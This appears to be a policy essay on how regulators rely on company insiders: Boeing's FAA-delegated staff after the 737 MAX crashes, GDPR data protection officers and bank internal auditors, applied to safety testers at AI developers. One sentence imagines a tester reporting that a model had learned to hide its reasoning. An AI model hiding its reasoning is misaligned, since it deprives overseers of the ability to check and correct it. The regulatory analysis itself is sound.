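A regulator can still fail to act on a warning it receives. FAA test pilots knew in 2016 that Boeing had redesigned MCAS, because the change affected flight tests they took part in. They didn't tell the FAA office that oversaw Boeing or the one that set pilot training, and both offices learned of the redesign only after the first 737 MAX crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found cases in which senior FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the plane's rudder cables.

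Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory who had no delegated role, warned his superiors in 2018 that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures. He recommended stopping production and later took his concerns to the FAA. The agency took five months to arrange an interview with him, and did so only after public pressure from Congress. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash, but the FAA could not have known that before investigating them.

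The FAA surveyed its own aviation safety staff in the winter after the second crash. Of those who replied in the department that certifies aircraft, 56% thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the percentage is uncertain. One employee compared facing Boeing in meetings to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, six of them senior, and there were more than 60 unit members for each engineer.

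Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, while the FAA was deciding whether the grounded 737 MAX could fly again, Boeing had improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### The reform of 2020

The U.S. Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each new unit member at a maker of large airliners. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid unit members and agency staff to talk to each other. The act also prohibits supervisors from interfering with a unit member's delegated work, and those who do can personally face a civil penalty.

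The act also dealt with the narrow duty that had let the MCAS test go unreported. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command. If a manufacturer leaves something out, the unit member has a protected way to speak up. An AI law could likewise combine a company duty to disclose with protection for employees who speak up.

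In 2024, another law added annual ethics training for unit members (*49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*). Training may help members recognise undue pressure, but the 2016 survey suggests that most already knew how to report it.

Boeing itself opened a confidential reporting portal in 2019, moved management of the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. Its board also adopted a rule for recovering bonuses from executives who compromise safety through misconduct or careless supervision.

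### What was still wrong in 2024

The 2020 act also ordered an independent expert panel to review Boeing's arrangements. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still punish unit members through their salaries or furlough rankings. Some employees said they had missed an expected raise after mentioning safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Others said managers treated them differently or reassigned them, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety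 ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Boeing says it strictly prohibits retaliation.

Retaliation through a smaller raise is very hard to police. Suppose a unit member rejects a test in March and gets a 2% raise in December while her colleagues get 4%. On a salary of $150,000 she loses $3,000 a year, and her manager can say she was slow on another project, which may be true. If it isn't, she would have trouble proving it, and few people would hire a lawyer over $3,000. Her colleagues would still notice the smaller raise. The 2020 act works much better against open threats than against this kind of retaliation, and a developer that protected its safety staff only from dismissal would also leave them exposed to it.

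The panel itself also depended on Boeing. Its members signed confidentiality agreements with the company, which kept proprietary material out of the report, and requested documents through two company contacts. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The briefings may have been harmless, but they could have made nervous employees more careful about what they said.

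The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled unit members' findings.

That October, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) published an audit with 16 more recommendations for the FAA. The office judged the agency's efforts over the previous year "not effective", including its handling of complaints about undue pressure, as AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports. The FAA exceeded its minimum number of factory and supplier audits from 2021 to 2023, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024), but problems persisted. The inspector general doubted whether those audits could confirm that Boeing complied with the rules.

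In a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). Most of these employees presumably had no delegated role, but the survey gives some idea of the culture in which unit members work. If a unit member's whole team is cutting corners to meet a deadline, her legal independence will probably make her unpopular.

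### Why the FAA delegates anyway

The FAA lacks the staff to review every new Boeing design and manufacturing process (Stars and Stripes, 2021). If each of the 1,500 unit members spent a quarter of her time on delegated work, the FAA would need 375 full-time engineers to replace them, more than 15 times as many as its Boeing office had. At $200,000 each, they would cost $75 million a year. The government could afford that or charge it to Boeing, but it would still have to find the engineers, and many of the best candidates already work for Boeing.

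The FAA would find it harder to replace the knowledge of manufacturers' engineers than the hours they spend on certification. An engineer who has spent ten years on a flight control system knows which tests are easy to pass and which failures her colleagues worry about. If she moved to the FAA, her knowledge would slowly go out of date. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate certification work to manufacturers for the same reason.

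The safety record also supports delegation. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had a single passenger death, while manufacturers were certifying much of their own work. Better engines, training and air traffic control explain some of this, and the figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. Still, a system that routinely approved dangerous planes would probably have produced more crashes.

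Unions representing FAA staff made the best case against further delegation. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX, they warned against relying on Boeing's unit without a "second set of eyes" from FAA engineers. They argued that audits months or years later were unlikely to find a bad design, and that the plane would already be carrying passengers by then. The unions had jobs to protect, but the 737 MAX showed that they were right about the danger. Delegation works best when the regulator reviews the new and critical parts itself, and for AI those parts would include most of what a safety team studies.

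### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These organisations include public bodies and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer, who may be an employee or an outside contractor, advises the organisation on privacy law, checks whether it complies, and acts as the privacy authority's contact point.

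A company chooses its data protection officer, but under Article 38 of the GDPR it can't instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. It must give her resources and access to its data operations, and she reports directly to the highest level of management. The company must also give her contact details to the data protection authority. She may consult the authority on any matter where she thinks it appropriate, without a manager's approval.

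The ban on dismissing an officer for doing her job doesn't settle what happens when the company gives a different reason. In 2018, the German engineering company Leistritz dismissed its head of legal affairs, who was also its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and moving the work to outside firms. German law requires a serious reason to dismiss such an officer, even when the dismissal is unrelated to her data protection work. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may offer this extra protection as long as companies can still remove an officer who is unqualified or doesn't do the job.

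An employer that wants to get rid of a critic rarely says so and can easily use a reorganisation as an excuse, a problem that has come up repeatedly at AI companies. Under the German rule, a reorganisation alone normally isn't reason enough for dismissal, so the employee doesn't have to prove the hidden motive. The drawback is that a company may have to keep someone it genuinely no longer needs.

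In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a chip manufacturer had removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The court held that an officer has a conflict of interest if his other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data, because he would then be checking his own decisions. It left the German courts to determine whether this officer had such a conflict, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that the two jobs were incompatible. Internal auditors similarly decline to check their own work.

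Privacy authorities enforce this rule. In 2022 Berlin's authority fined a retail company €525,000 because its data protection officer also managed two firms that processed data for it, so he was supervising himself. The GDPR's maximum fine for breaking the rules on these officers is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

European privacy authorities collected more than 17,000 replies for a joint review of data protection officers, published by the European Data Protection Board in January 2024. Most of the officers said that they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do their job. But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, too little expertise or no regular access to top management. These findings rest largely on the officers' own accounts, and an officer who knows what her employer wants may act on it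 without being instructed.

The officer's duty to the authority is also weaker than her title suggests. She has to cooperate with it, but the GDPR doesn't require her to report her employer's violations. A company that loses personal data has to notify the authority, usually within 72 hours, and name the officer as a contact. Officials can then ask her what happened, though she may know only what her colleagues have told her.

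### Bank internal audit and the supervisor

Bank internal auditors answer to the board, but banking supervisors also depend on their work. The international guidance is *The internal audit function in banks* (2012), published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. The guidance isn't law, so each country applies it through its own rules.

A bank's board or its audit committee appoints the head of internal audit and approves any dismissal. Supervisors can read the audit reports and meet the head without management present. They can compare the reports with what executives have told them, then ask why a problem the auditors found last year still exists. Like external auditors, supervisors should first check that the internal team is good enough to rely on.

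The auditor writes her usual report for the board, knowing that the supervisor may read it, so she doesn't have to approach the supervisor with an accusation. Routine meetings with the supervisor also help, because a manager can't infer from one that she has complained about him. If AI safety staff met a regulator every month, whether or not anything was wrong, an engineer with a concern would attract less attention than if she had to request a meeting.

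A drawback of regular access is that an auditor who knows the supervisor will read her report may write it more cautiously. Similarly, auditors in one experiment rated a fraud risk lower when they reported to a board committee. Managers may also tell the auditor less. Supervisors can reduce this risk by treating a problem that the bank found and fixed more leniently than one it ignored.

In Britain, the head of internal audit at a large bank also has a personal duty to regulators. She needs a regulator's approval before taking the job, and the conduct rules for senior managers require her to disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. If she fails to do so, they can fine her or ban her from the industry. Of all the arrangements described here, this comes closest to full dual accountability, because she must give the regulator information even when it has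 not asked.

The Wells Fargo case shows that an independent reporting line is not enough to ensure that internal auditors do their duty. For years, employees of the American bank opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The bank eventually estimated that there might have been 3.5 million such accounts. Its internal auditors had access to the board, and its regulators could read their reports. In January 2025, after a long contested case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found that the former chief auditor, David Julian, and another senior auditor had failed in their duties over the scandal. It ordered Julian to pay $7 million and the other auditor to pay $1.5 million. The penalties came more than eight years after the scandal became public, which is very late for the customers, but they may still make other chief auditors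 more careful.

### Four conditions that AI developers lack

The table compares the three roles with the position of safety staff at AI developers.

| | Boeing unit member | Data protection officer | Bank's head of internal audit | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal aviation law | GDPR | National banking rules, based on Basel guidance | Company's contract; some whistleblower laws |
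| Who appoints | Boeing, with FAA approval | The company | The board or its audit committee | Managers |
| Who dismisses | Boeing from the job, the FAA from the delegated role | The company, but not for doing the job | The board or its audit committee | Managers |
| Direct channel | May talk to FAA staff | Contact point; may consult the authority | Supervisor reads reports and holds private meetings | Protected reports in some places |
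| Settled standards | Detailed | Broad rules, with guidance and court rulings | Detailed | Mostly the company's own |
| Licence | FAA's approval, which it can withdraw | None, though the law requires expertise | Regulator's approval in Britain | None |
| Regulator's staff | Skilled but far too few | Varies by country | Examiners who specialise in banks | Few |
| Penalty on a person | For supervisors who interfere | On the company, not the officer | Fines and bans in some countries | None in the main AI laws for a misleading company report |

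The lack of settled standards may be the most serious gap. An aircraft engineer can compare a test with a published requirement, and another engineer can check her answer. An AI tester often has only her own judgment of whether a safeguard is good enough. If the law made her certify that a model was safe, a regulator would find it very hard to tell a dishonest certificate from a mistaken one. The tester might also refuse to sign anything, or sign whatever her manager wrote. It would be more realistic at first for her to certify only that she ran the listed tests, that the report describes the results accurately and that nobody changed her conclusions.

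Employees who certify only that a product meets specific standards also need a broad right to raise concerns outside those standards. Boeing and the FAA both said the 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements, and the unit members, Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, had little reason to look beyond them. Standards for AI are likely to be worse than aviation's for many years, so more of the important dangers will fall outside them.

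No professional body licenses AI safety testers. None of the three older roles has a licence quite like a doctor's, but the FAA can remove a unit member and British regulators can ban a senior auditor. An employee in one of these roles therefore risks a penalty her employer doesn't control, and she can tell a manager who wants a softer finding that signing it would end her career. An AI tester fired for refusing can probably find another job, but she wouldn't risk a licence by giving in. Licensing AI testers would require an agreed body of knowledge to examine them on, much of which would be out of date within a couple of years.

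Regulators also need staff who can understand what an employee tells them. The FAA had 24 engineers overseeing Boeing, decades of experience and detailed rules, and it still didn't understand MCAS. The EU's AI Office is short of staff, and the California office that receives incident reports mainly deals with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. If a tester told such an office that a model had learned to hide its reasoning, the office might well do no more than acknowledge the report. Giving safety staff a direct channel to regulators before regulators can evaluate their reports would expose the staff to retaliation for very little benefit.

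The largest fines under the AI laws fall on companies, so a manager who pressures a tester may pay nothing. In aviation, it has been easier to write personal penalties into law than to use them. In February 2022, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the two Democrats who had led the House inquiry into the 737 MAX, complained to the inspector general that the FAA was reluctant to consider civil action against Boeing or the individuals responsible.

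Lawmakers could still introduce a penalty for interference before the other three conditions, because it doesn't depend on them. An official who knows nothing about AI can establish that a manager rewrote a tester's conclusion, or moved her to another team the week after she refused to change it. The penalty should fall on the manager who interfered, not on a tester whose judgment turned out to be wrong. If testers risked a fine for every danger they missed, few sensible people would take the job, and those who did would tend to call every model dangerous.
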